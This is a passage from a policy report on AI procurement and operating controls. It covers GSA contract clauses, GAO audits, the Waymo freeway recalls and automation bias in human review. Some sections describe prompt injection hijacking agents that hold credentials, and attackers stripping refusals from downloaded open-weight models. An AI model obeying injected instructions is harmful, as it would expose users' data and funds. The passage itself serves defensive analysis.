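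GSA's clause gives the government the right to run automated assessments of a language model for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors" that it chooses. Resistance to prompt injection could be one of those factors. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a technology writer's blog post on the clause, adds that the government can test the system as configured for its own users. The contractor must use its best efforts to provide the tools. An agency can therefore test the assistant with its real permissions and filters, which is useful because the assistant may behave quite differently from the model alone.

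The clause is weaker on results. According to Will, the contractor must use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model to prioritise accuracy when users ask for facts, and must have it acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete. A vendor could make reasonable efforts and still sell a model that often gets facts wrong. To show a breach, the agency would have to argue about how the vendor built the model, which is what the agency can see least clearly.

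M-25-22 contains no numerical threshold for robustness. Its numbers are deadlines for agencies and suggested intervals between evaluations. Published accounts of the GSA clause don't mention a threshold either, and the numbers they report are time limits and a cap on liability. For example, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that the contractor has 72 hours to notify the government of a material violation. A vendor could therefore meet every deadline with a model that attackers hijack in one of every ten attempts.

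Federal rules allow an agency to set its own performance threshold in a contract, but each office has to write the term itself. M-25-22 encourages agencies to require vendors to meet performance standards before deploying a new version, and to return to the previous version if the new one falls short. It also suggests tying payment to performance. The benefits office could require no more than two successes on the 628-scenario test, repeated with new scenarios for every major version.

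The European Union's model clauses for public buyers of AI come closer to requiring a result. A group of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission published the current version in March 2025, and public bodies can choose to attach it to their contracts. For high-risk systems, the clauses require the supplier to deliver an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and their wording closely follows Article 15 of the AI Act. The buyer and supplier record the accuracy levels and protective measures in annexes.

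These clauses don't set a number either, but the annexes are an obvious place for the buyer to add one. A public body that signs the clauses now can hold a supplier to duties like those in Article 15 by contract, before the legal duties begin. But if the annex repeats the words "appropriate level" without defining them, the contract's protection will be as vague as Article 15's.

### Notice when the product changes

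A vendor can change a hosted model without the buyer's involvement. GSA's clause requires the contractor to tell the government within seven days about any material change that weakens safety guardrails, increases bias, or reduces the model's performance or truthfulness. Zava points out that the seven days start when the contractor identifies the change, so the notice isn't advance warning.

Suppose the benefits office receives 100 hostile emails a day, and an update raises their success rate from 0.1% to 1%. Successful attacks would go from one every ten days to one a day. If the vendor sends its notice on the last permitted day, the office should expect about seven successful attacks by then, plus one for each day the vendor took to notice the problem. If one success could expose thousands of claimants' files, seven days is too long, and the office would need some protection that works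 before the vendor sends a notice.

The duty to notify also seems to cover only changes to the product. If an unchanged model becomes less robust because attackers have obtained a better model, the contractor has made no "material change", so the buyer has to find the problem through its own tests.

A forced upgrade to a new model can make a system easier to attack, because more capable models are not always more secure. Under GSA's clause, as Zava describes it, a contractor must use reasonable efforts to let the government try the new model alongside the old one. The overlap should be at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one.

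That is enough time to run a test the agency already has but hardly enough to design one. Zava says that a buyer without its own test suite has only "a countdown". The right to return to an earlier version, which M-25-22 encourages, can also be used only while somebody still runs that version. In September 2026, Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice that it would retire one of its Claude Sonnet models.

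Many agencies buy AI through a contractor that resells or builds on another company's model. If the developer retires that model, the contractor only has to tell the agency within five business days and make its best efforts to provide the replacement when it becomes available. The agency's contract is with the contractor, so the agency can't oblige the developer to keep the old version running.

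### Monitoring after the purchase

A contract can give the buyer the information it needs for monitoring, but someone still has to review it. For agents, GSA's clause requires a summary of recorded intermediate actions, the sources the system retrieved and any access by human reviewers. The vendor must make this summary available through a documented interface. Zava notes that the requirement applies only to functions that the system performs and records, and recommends getting a summary during a trial to see what is missing.

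For the benefits office, a useful record would show which email the assistant was reading when it opened a second claimant's file. Without it, investigators might see that the assistant opened the wrong file but never find the message that caused it. Then they couldn't warn other offices about the attack or add it to the next test.

A quarterly evaluation works well for slow changes, such as a gradual shift in the kinds of claim people make, but poorly for attacks, because someone could publish a working attack the day after one evaluation and use it for three months before the next. Contracts can shorten this delay by requiring the vendor to report attacks that succeed against its other customers. The GSA notice duty doesn't clearly cover such reports, since a newly discovered attack is not a change to the model.

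### Suspension and exit

If the assistant turns out to be unsafe, the office can stop using it, because GSA's clause lets the government suspend use of a language model "at any time". According to Will, the June draft had allowed suspension until the contractor satisfactorily addressed performance problems. The final wording gives the government more freedom, but it no longer explicitly ties resuming use to repairing the system.

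Suspension is the strongest protection in the clause because it works even when nobody understands the fault. But the office must still answer its emails while the assistant is suspended. If it has reassigned the staff who used to do this, it may keep a fragile assistant running to avoid a backlog of unpaid claims. A right to suspend is therefore more useful to a buyer that has kept another way of doing the job.

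The same is true of switching to another vendor. M-25-22 requires contracts to address "vendor lock-in", where switching becomes too expensive, through terms such as data portability and knowledge transfer. These terms affect robustness as well as the budget, because a vendor has less reason to repair a weakness for a customer who can't leave. M-25-22 also recommends that agencies decide in advance what would make them retire a system, and a failed robustness test could be one of those triggers.

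A buyer may still have to pay part of the cost of leaving, even when the vendor is at fault. GSA capped a contractor's liability for decommissioning costs at 25% of the affected order when the government terminates for cause. If the benefits office had placed a $2 million order and spent $800,000 on removing the assistant, it could recover at most $500,000.

### What federal buyers have managed so far

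These rights help only if the buyer has people who can use them. GAO interviewed officials at five federal agencies and examined 13 AI purchases at four of them: the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs, and GSA. Officials from all five agencies reported difficulty getting access to experts such as data scientists, defining requirements and contract terms, and choosing suitable tests.

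Veterans Affairs officials buying a system to help process benefits claims struggled to write good criteria for choosing a vendor because they lacked technical expertise. Maven officials said their early contracts had no clear requirements, so they couldn't hold vendors accountable for what they delivered each week. They have since added performance requirements. NIST officials told GAO that well-defined, universal AI tests don't exist yet.

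The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used an existing contract to buy an AI tool to help communities plan for disasters, because a new contract would have taken too long. The existing contract limited the terms FEMA could add, so the agency couldn't require the vendor to test the tool after the purchase. Veterans Affairs officials said an ordinary contract can take two years to award, by which time the product they assessed may well be out of date.

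GAO's clearest example of a robustness problem is a FEMA system that assessed storm damage from aerial images. Officials found that it had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling. They also expected it to be less accurate in regions that looked different from those in its training images, a problem known as distribution shift. They told the vendor but kept no record of what they said. FEMA then continued with the vendor for another 12 months, and other staff using the same contract elsewhere in the country might not have known about the weakness. Homeland Security told GAO in February 2026 that it had retired the system.

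Veterans Affairs made a similar mistake with software that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thinking. It dropped the software in January 2023 because the improvement was too small to justify the cost. It recorded no lessons, although it had several other AI purchases related to suicide prevention. None of the four agencies' policies required staff to collect lessons. GAO recommended that all four change this, and they agreed.

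GAO chose the 13 purchases for variety, so they don't show how common these problems are. They also can't show whether M-25-22 works, because the contracts date from September 2018 to February 2025, before the memo. But the memo calls for agencies to do more testing and negotiation, and the officials GAO interviewed were already short of people who could do either.

### Buyers as regulators

A contract is a poor replacement for a regulator, even when the buyer has expert staff, because it protects only the parties that signed it. If a benefits office negotiates a strong clause and a hospital using the same model does not, the vendor can give the office extra filters and leave the hospital exposed. Attackers can also practise on the hospital and use what they learn against the benefits office.

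A regulator can collect reports of failures from every user of a product, while a buyer usually sees only the failures it experiences itself. The four agencies in GAO's audit weren't systematically collecting lessons even within their own departments. Buyers also have mixed motives. The benefits office chose the assistant to save time, so the officials who would have to declare it unsafe may be the same people who argued for buying it.

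The government can also use its buying power for purposes other than robustness. An early version of GSA's clause included a list of "unbiased AI principles", which the final version dropped. *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reports that Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, welcomed the narrower text but thought that "reasonable efforts" still left officials some room to put political pressure on vendors. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that nobody could be sure what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. A measurable requirement, such as a maximum attack success rate, would leave less room for such pressure than a vague one.

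Vendors can also decline to sell to the government. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, told Will that parts of the clause could still make it harder for technology companies to do so. If the vendor with the most robust product decided the paperwork wasn't worth it, a strict clause would leave agencies with a worse choice of products.

Buyers have some advantages over regulators. They know where the system will run and what people will use it for. They can reject a product because it did badly in a test, whereas a regulator normally has to show that somebody broke a rule. Procurement can also move faster than legislation. These advantages help a buyer decide whether a product suits a particular use, but they don't help the buyer protect anyone else.

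### Can purchasing power force a technical fix?

A large customer can sometimes get a whole industry to improve its products. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US federal agencies, is a recent attempt. For most of the programme's history, a company had to write a long security plan describing hundreds of controls and wait while assessors and officials reviewed it. FedRAMP also set repair deadlines, such as 30 days for a high-severity flaw, but much of the effort went into the documents.

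In 2025 FedRAMP began an overhaul called 20x. Providers now supply more automated evidence of how their systems are configured and fewer written descriptions. In new rules on vulnerabilities, FedRAMP also asks them to judge whether an attacker could reach and exploit each flaw, and to deal with the most dangerous ones within days. Federal buyers thus use their purchasing power to push for technical fixes. They don't specify how to repair a flaw, but a provider that wants their business has to be able to repair it quickly.

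A repair deadline would work well for parts of an AI system that engineers know how to fix, such as a mistake in the software that checks an assistant's permissions. It would help less with the model, because nobody knows how to fix its underlying vulnerability to attacks. A vendor can usually block a particular attack soon after someone reports it. If 100 copies of that attack arrive each day and half succeed, blocking it in three days instead of 30 reduces the expected successes from 1,500 to 150. But the attacker can then reword the attack, and the vendor has to start again.

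American carmakers had resisted airbags for years, arguing that few customers wanted them. In the mid-1980s, the US General Services Administration (GSA) ordered about 5,000 Ford Tempos with driver's airbags, which gave Ford a guaranteed customer and some experience of making the cars. Ford soon offered the same equipment to the public.

The order for five thousand cars helped to show that airbags were practical, but it was a tiny share of a market of about ten million cars a year, so it alone didn't put airbags in most cars. In 1984 the government had also adopted a rule that phased in automatic crash protection, which carmakers could satisfy with airbags or automatic seat belts. In 1991 Congress required airbags in all new cars by the 1998 model year.

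GSA could order airbags because they already existed; General Motors had sold about 10,000 cars with them in the 1970s. GSA could also specify exactly what it wanted and check that each car had it. No vendor sells a language model that is immune to prompt injection, so a government that ordered one would get either no bids or a promise it couldn't verify. The government also has less influence over this market than its size suggests. GAO reports that Congress recently appropriated about $1.7 billion for AI across the government, while companies invested more than $250 billion in AI in 2024.

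An agency could require system-design safeguards. For example, an assistant could be required to commit to a plan before it reads any untrusted content, as CaMeL does, and to have only the permissions the plan needs. Engineers have built working versions of these safeguards, and an inspector can check whether a product has them. A large order might persuade vendors to offer such designs as standard products and to improve them. The agency would have to accept an assistant that completes fewer tasks, which M-25-22 does not require it to do.

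## Can operating controls make a fragile AI system safe enough to use?

Even a careful buyer is likely to end up with a system that sometimes fails. The organisation that runs it then depends on operating controls, the rules and routines that apply once a system is in use. Some keep the system away from conditions it handles badly, while others catch its failures or limit the damage. Each control needs something else to work, such as a record of what the system did or another way of doing the job, and an organisation can easily adopt the control on paper without having that in place.

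### From launch to retirement

Operating limits specify who may use a system, for what task, where and when. For self-driving cars, engineers call these limits the operational design domain, which can cover road layout, speed limits and weather, as McDermid and colleagues explain. A company may need permission to widen them. In November 2025 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved a larger domain, including San Diego and Sacramento, for Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*.

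To set an operating limit, an organisation has to know which conditions make the system fail, and somebody or something then has to recognise those conditions in time, which can be just as hard. On faster roads, Waymo's cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). While Waymo worked on a repair, it tightened the cars' weather limits and updated their maps, and NHTSA recorded that every affected car had these changes by 20 April 2026. Yet in May, Waymo had to pause its Atlanta service after cars ran into water during flash floods, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. Weather limits are hard to enforce in flash floods because the floods are hard to forecast.

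In a staged release, an organisation gives a new system to a few users first and adds more if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a service handles 100,000 requests a day and a new version fails badly on one request in 10,000. If 1% of requests go to the new version, it will fail about once every ten days instead of ten times a day. But the trial would have to run for about 30 days to have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure, and somebody has to notice it. Attackers may also ignore a small trial and wait for the full release.

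Drift monitoring means comparing a system's current inputs and results with those from a period when it worked well. Changes in the inputs show up quickly, but it can take much longer to find out whether the answers are still right. A bank, for example, may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. Drift monitoring is better at detecting gradual change than a single successful attack, which hardly moves an average.

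Rollback returns a system to an earlier version. It fixes a fault only if the newer version introduced it and a working copy of the earlier one is available, so it doesn't help with a weakness that every version has, such as susceptibility to prompt injection. It also restores only the software, and doesn't retract an email that an agent has already sent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore recommends measuring the outside effects that remain after a restoration.

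Incident response means containing a failure, finding its cause, repairing it and warning others. David C recommends logging enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including all of the model's inputs and outputs. Failed attempts to use a tool deserve particular attention, because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works. Someone on duty also needs the authority to act, because a contractual right to suspend a product is of little use if the only person who can invoke it is unavailable.

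Retiring a system should include cancelling its passwords and access keys, because attackers can exploit a forgotten, unmonitored agent that can still log in. If the buyer set triggers for retirement at purchase, managers should follow them, because the staff who depend on the system will usually prefer to keep it.

### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo tried to get past Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. It drove briefly onto the shoulder (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that video showed an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

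On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on California's freeways. A spokesperson called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*). The order applied only in California, but Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. It also kept providing more than half a million rides a week on city streets (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

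Waymo had already restricted freeway driving twice that year because of construction zones, as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes.

| Failures in 2026 | Limit | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| April: six entries into planned construction zones in Phoenix, past ramp-closure signs | Restrictions on freeway driving | Operational changes to improve the response to closures |
| 18 May: seven cars drove between cones into lanes with active construction in the Bay Area | Nationwide freeway pause | New software on every affected car by 29 June |
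| 1 October to 9 November: 11 closed-lane incidents | California's bar and a second nationwide pause | None by 30 November |

Each limit removed the danger as soon as it took effect, because a car that stays off the freeway can't drive into a freeway construction zone. Nobody had to understand the fault first. The limits were also easy to enforce. The DMV's order is a process control, but no driver could ignore it, because Waymo owns the cars and its software chooses their routes.

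The limit came late, though. Before the DMV acted, Waymo's cars had eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo reported no injuries or collisions, but that was partly luck, since a driverless car entering a work zone at speed could easily have hit someone.

The limit also did not make the cars better at recognising a closed lane. According to the recall report, the May failures happened because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The June update changed how the cars ranked these hazards, improved their recognition of construction zones and made them slow down when they might be in one. Waymo began resuming freeway driving on 25 June, although Sataua dates the gradual return of freeway rides to late July. By October the cars were entering closed lanes again.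 The DMV will lift its restriction only when Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem.

This will be hard to demonstrate because the failures are rare. In May, Waymo said its cars passed through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. If that was still true in the autumn, they made at least 400,000 passages in the 40 days to 9 November, with 11 known failures, or about one in 36,000. The failure rate on freeways must have been higher, because the 10,000 daily passages include city streets. Even so, a few thousand successful passages would be weak evidence that a repair had worked.

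### Two recalls and a good crash record

Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, each covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole fleet. One was for the closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no permanent remedy for that problem, so it kept the cars off freeways as a temporary one. The other was for failures to obey police officers directing traffic by hand. Waymo filed it after a collision in which one of its cars had followed an officer's directions until something temporarily obstructed the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had already finished updating the software on 6 November.

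An operating limit would have been a poor solution to the second problem. Police can direct traffic at almost any junction, so the operator could be certain of avoiding them only by stopping the service.

A software update doesn't guarantee a repair either. In late 2025 Waymo released an update meant to make its cars wait for stopped school buses, and NHTSA is investigating whether it worked. Claims Journal reports that most of the known violations came after Waymo announced the fix was in place. Investigators could discover this only because somebody kept counting violations after the update.

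Waymo's crash record is the main argument for letting the city service continue. The company found that, over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death. An independent study of about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*.

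Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that such figures are hard to interpret because Waymo's cars and software keep changing. They are also little help in judging the freeway problem, because a car that drives through a work zone without hitting anyone adds nothing to the count of injury crashes. The record can look excellent until a worker is in the way. The DMV could accept Waymo's figures and still be right to bar its cars from freeways. The bar also creates risk if passengers who would have taken a Waymo drive themselves instead.

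### When human review matches a technical fix

Waymo could exclude freeways because it knew where the failures happened. Many organisations can't tell which cases their system will get wrong, so they have people check its output.

Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs a month and 1% of them are wrong. If reviewers catch 80% of the 100 errors, 20 get through. A technical fix that cut the error rate to 0.2% would also leave 20 errors, without any review, so in this example review fully substitutes for the fix.

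People tend to become less attentive when errors are rare, so an organisation that uses both may let through more errors than it expects. If reviewers catch only half of the remaining 20 errors instead of 80%, ten get through instead of four.

| Error rate | Errors in 10,000 outputs | Share reviewers catch | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | No review | 100 |
| 1% | 100 | 80% | 20 |
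| 0.2% | 20 | No review | 20 |
| 0.2% | 20 | 80%, as expected | 4 |
| 0.2% | 20 | 50% | 10 |

A smaller fix could leave the number of missed errors unchanged. If it cut the error rate to 0.5% but the share caught fell to 60%, reviewers would miss 20 of the 50 errors, as many as before.

Review also takes more time per error caught as errors become rarer. At two minutes per output, checking everything takes about 333 hours a month. That is about four hours for each of the 80 errors caught at first, but 33 hours for each of the ten caught after the fix cuts the error rate to 0.2%. Most managers would then be tempted to review less.

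A manager can't tell from a system's accuracy how much human review it will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To make both 76% reliable, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

### How often reviewers catch errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

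When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A hospital relying on either group to correct the software would have caught fewer than half of its errors. The suggestions were simulated, and 30% of the later ones were wrong, so these figures can't predict what happens with a real product. Readers might trust a more accurate product more and find its few errors harder to catch.

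In another simulation, 223 health professionals made less accurate diagnoses when an AI system gave them wrong advice than when they had no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, which cites this study, adds that people defer more to a system when its output is harder to check. Explanations of the system's reasoning don't reliably help, and sometimes increase trust in a wrong answer.

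The 80% in the worked example may therefore be too high. Doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors researchers had planted, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). If reviewers in the example caught 30%, 70 errors would get through instead of 20. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a controlled study in which 36 people supervising a coding agent felt confident but missed defects that produced no visible sign. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a fault.

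Doctors don't always copy an AI system's output. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in ordinary clinical practice, compared the notes of doctors whose patients had used a chatbot with those of doctors whose patients had not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and there were no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is reassuring about routine use, but the comparison didn't isolate cases in which the chatbot was wrong, which are the ones a reviewer is meant to catch.

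People also miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, even without an AI suggestion. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to search cluttered images for tools, a task similar to screening baggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did.

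A second reviewer may not make up for this. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) points out that people who see the same low rate of positive cases can develop the same bias, so they tend to miss the same cases. Managers can mix known examples into the work to make errors seem more common, which might keep reviewers alert. The known examples also let managers measure how many errors reviewers catch, which few managers otherwise know.

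### Breast screening with one reader or two

Breast screening involves both of these risks. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists read hundreds of images a week, most of which show no cancer, and in many programmes two radiologists read each one. MASAI, a randomised trial in a public Swedish programme, tested a different arrangement. Software scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could also see the software's findings.

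The new arrangement found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 5.0 for standard double reading, and cut the reading work by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. False alarms did not rise significantly. The new arrangement could still have missed cancers in new ways, so the researchers also counted interval cancers, which come to light between screening rounds, and found 12% fewer with AI. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but the trial was designed to show that the new arrangement was no worse.

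The design probably helped because a person still read every examination and the software directed extra attention to the riskiest ones. But the software also performed well, so MASAI is better evidence for dividing work sensibly between people and software than for relying on reviewers to compensate for a fragile model.

MASAI also tested only one version of the software, 1.7. When researchers later compared it with version 2.1 on past examinations, the share of screen-detected cancers that received the top score rose from 87.1% to 93.5%, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The newer version appears to be an improvement, but installing it would also change which women's scans get a second reader, so a clinic that does so should check its results and workload again.

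Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, protected readers from automation bias more directly by having two radiologists read each examination without seeing the software's result. If the software's risk score passed a set threshold, the case went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had selected it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this arrangement outperformed conventional reading. It saves less work than MASAI's because two people still read every examination.

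### Four conditions for relying on process

The evidence from Waymo and from these studies suggests that people and routines can do the work of a technical fix under four conditions:

1. **Errors are visible.** Someone can recognise a failure without redoing the whole task.
2. **Harm is slow or reversible.** There is time to respond, or a way to undo the damage.
3. **Actions are bounded.** Even a complete failure can do only limited harm.
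4. **Failures are independent.** One failure doesn't mean that many others are happening at once, and the checks don't miss the same cases as the system.

Adding more checkers helps when they catch different errors, but does little for errors that leave nothing on the page to see. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and had several AI systems look for them. The best system found 71 and the worst 30, but together they found 93, because they often missed different errors. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information. Litvak didn't count false alarms, which would also increase with more checkers.

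Waymo's failures were correlated. Three cars entered the same closure on 5 November, presumably because they ran the same software and met the same cones. One human driver's mistake at a closure would be weaker evidence that the next driver was about to repeat it. Safety engineers call failures with a shared cause common-mode failures, and because of them a response team sized for one incident at a time may face several at once.

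Keeping a system out of dangerous conditions requires less than detecting its errors. The ban on freeway driving would have worked even if nobody could see the errors, because it removed the situations in which they occurred. Waymo only needed a boundary it could identify and enforce.

### A summariser, a hospital alert and an agent

| Condition | Document summariser | Hospital alert model | Agent holding credentials |
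|---|---|---|---|
| Errors are visible | False statements are, omissions rarely | False alarms are, missed patients are not | Often not, because a hijacked action can look routine |
| Harm is slow or reversible | Usually | Hours to respond, but sometimes permanent harm | Often immediate and permanent |
| Actions are bounded | Yes, it only produces text | Yes, it only raises alerts | Only as far as its permissions are |
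| Failures are independent | Mostly | Not when equipment or patients change | Not when one attack reaches many agents |

Suppose a company uses a summariser to help staff decide which long reports to read. The company can probably manage the risk of false statements through operating controls. If the summary links each claim to a passage in the report, staff can check claims fairly easily, and anyone who notices a mistake can go back to the report.

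Omissions are harder to guard against. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested five kinds of remedy for AI checkers that overlook missing information in clinical notes, and none made the checkers reliable enough to use on a single note. Doctors in the patient-message study caught only about a quarter to a third of omissions, roughly the same share as for other errors. For a sample of reports, a checker could read the original and list its important points before looking at the summary. Where overlooking one clause in a contract could cost millions, the operating limits should require someone to read the contract itself.

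A hospital alert model estimates which patients are likely to deteriorate. Staff notice its false alarms but may not learn that it missed a patient until that patient is seriously ill. They may also check patients less because no alert has sounded. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls a clinician's failure to act because the AI didn't prompt it an omission error.

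The main protection is for nurses to keep doing their usual rounds. Suppose 20 patients on a ward deteriorate each month, and rounds alone identify 12 of them in time. The hospital adds a model that flags 15 of the 20. If the rounds still catch 60% of the other five, only two patients are missed. Encouraged by this, the hospital reduces its rounds until they catch only 20% of the patients the model misses. Four patients are now missed, which is still fewer than the eight missed with rounds alone.

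Then the laboratory changes its equipment, which changes the readings, and the model flags only five of the 20. The reduced rounds catch three of the other 15 and miss 12, more than before the hospital bought the model. Full rounds would have missed six. These invented figures illustrate how a process can compensate for a fragile model until the organisation starts using the model to replace the process.

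The hospital can reduce this risk by first recording the model's predictions without showing them to staff. During this period, the hospital should follow the outcomes of all patients, whether or not they triggered an alert, and check the results separately for each ward and patient group. Results are harder to interpret after launch, because a correct alert can look like a false one if staff treat the patient in response and the patient stays well.

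Process controls alone are least suited to an agent that holds credentials. Suppose an attacker hijacks an agent that pays invoices and makes it send them £500 every minute. If the finance team takes an hour to notice, which would be quick, the company has lost £30,000. David C advises designers to assume that a hijacked agent could do as much damage as an attacker with direct access to its tools.

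Human approval helps less than it might seem to, because a fraudulent invoice can look like the hundred genuine ones before it, and the reviewer is used to an agent that is nearly always right. Stopping agents often also has limits. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, but an agent can make a payment in fewer steps than that.

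The company can make the agent more like the summariser by limiting what it can do. If the payment system caps the agent's spending at £1,000 a day, the first day's loss is at most £1,000, however slowly the team responds. If the bank holds payments to new accounts for 24 hours, the team has time to cancel them. Review and incident response then become useful, but only because these technical limits have made the harm smaller and slower.

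### Models that anyone can download

Several operating controls work only if somebody keeps control of the model. When a developer releases a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), anyone who downloads them can run a private copy. The developer can't see how people use that copy, limit the number of attempts, suspend an account or switch the model off.

Attackers who download a model can retrain their copy to remove its refusals, and they can also use it to practise. Limits on attempts per account don't apply to a downloaded copy, so an attacker can try a million wordings unnoticed and then use the best one against any organisation that runs the same model. That organisation's monitoring may record only the final attack, without the failed attempts that would have given early warning.

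Repairs to open models are also much harder to deliver. Waymo was able to update all 3,871 cars in its June recall within two weeks because it owned them. A developer can publish a safer version of an open model, but people who prefer the old one can keep using it, so the developer can only ask users to roll back or retire a version.

Stealing a closed model's weights would have many of the same effects. McDermid and colleagues note that Google DeepMind's safety framework has separate security controls to prevent such theft, because a thief could replicate the model.

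However, an organisation that uses an open model for its own work can gain some control. The hospital could keep a version it has tested for as long as it likes, run as many tests as it can afford and record everything the model does, without sending patients' data to a vendor. It could also return to an earlier version without asking anyone's permission. But it would have to do the monitoring and repairs itself, and small organisations may not have the staff. Open release therefore mainly takes control away from the developer and from people who rely on the developer to stop misuse by others.

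A developer can still stage the release, for instance by giving the model to a few testers, then offering it as a hosted service, and publishing the weights only if both stages go well. Publishing the weights is irreversible, so the developer has to find the serious weaknesses before most users and attackers can look for them.

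## What do other industries show about relying on process controls?

Much of the evidence on operating controls for AI comes from short experiments or one company's record. Factories, hospitals and airlines have relied on process controls for decades, so researchers can compare injuries, deaths or pollution with and without them. But hardly any of the studies separate the effect of a process control from the effect of equipment changes it led to, which is necessary to learn whether the control can replace a technical fix.

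### Do certified companies have fewer accidents?

ISO 9001 is an international standard for quality management. Like ISO/IEC 42001, its counterpart for AI, it covers how an organisation runs itself and sets no level of performance for its products. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, studied nearly 1,000 Californian companies, comparing those that adopted the standard with similar ones that didn't. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business, and those that survived grew faster. Safety improved much less. According to the abstract, injury rates fell slightly at the adopters, but the total cost of injuries did not.

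Matching accounts only for differences that researchers can measure. A company with an unusually good manager might both seek the certificate and outlast its rivals, and researchers would then attribute the manager's effect to the certificate. ISO 9001 also isn't a safety standard, so a large fall in injuries would have been surprising.

OHSAS 18001, since replaced by ISO 45001, was a standard for managing health and safety at work. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, point out that such standards require only processes and procedures, so a certified workplace may not be safe. They compared certified American workplaces with uncertified ones. BSI, which sells certification, reports that the study covered about 300 certified workplaces and found 20% fewer cases of injury and illness at them. BSI calls this conclusive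 proof, which is too strong because the companies chose whether to be certified.

Bureau Veritas, another certifier, reports that workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries than those that didn't, and that after certification they had 20% fewer cases than matched workplaces over the same period. A buyer looking for a safe supplier benefits from both differences. But if a government made the certificate compulsory, buyers could no longer use it to identify companies that were already careful, and only the improvement after certification would remain. The same would probably happen with an AI management certificate if every vendor had to have one.

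Management systems might help most in complicated operations. Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014) studied 211 US-listed manufacturers in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* and found that safety improved more after certification than they would have expected without it. The gains were larger where operations were complex and tightly coupled, so that trouble in one step quickly spread to others. That is encouraging for AI agents, which often work in such settings, although the companies studied were all large manufacturers that had volunteered for certification.

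None of these results separates the effect of procedures from the effect of engineering. Under OHSAS 18001, companies had to consider removing a hazard, or fitting an engineering control such as a machine guard, before they relied on warnings and instructions. A certified factory may have fewer injuries because its managers held more meetings or because the meetings led them to buy guards for the presses, and the 20% figure includes both effects.

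### Laws that require a plan

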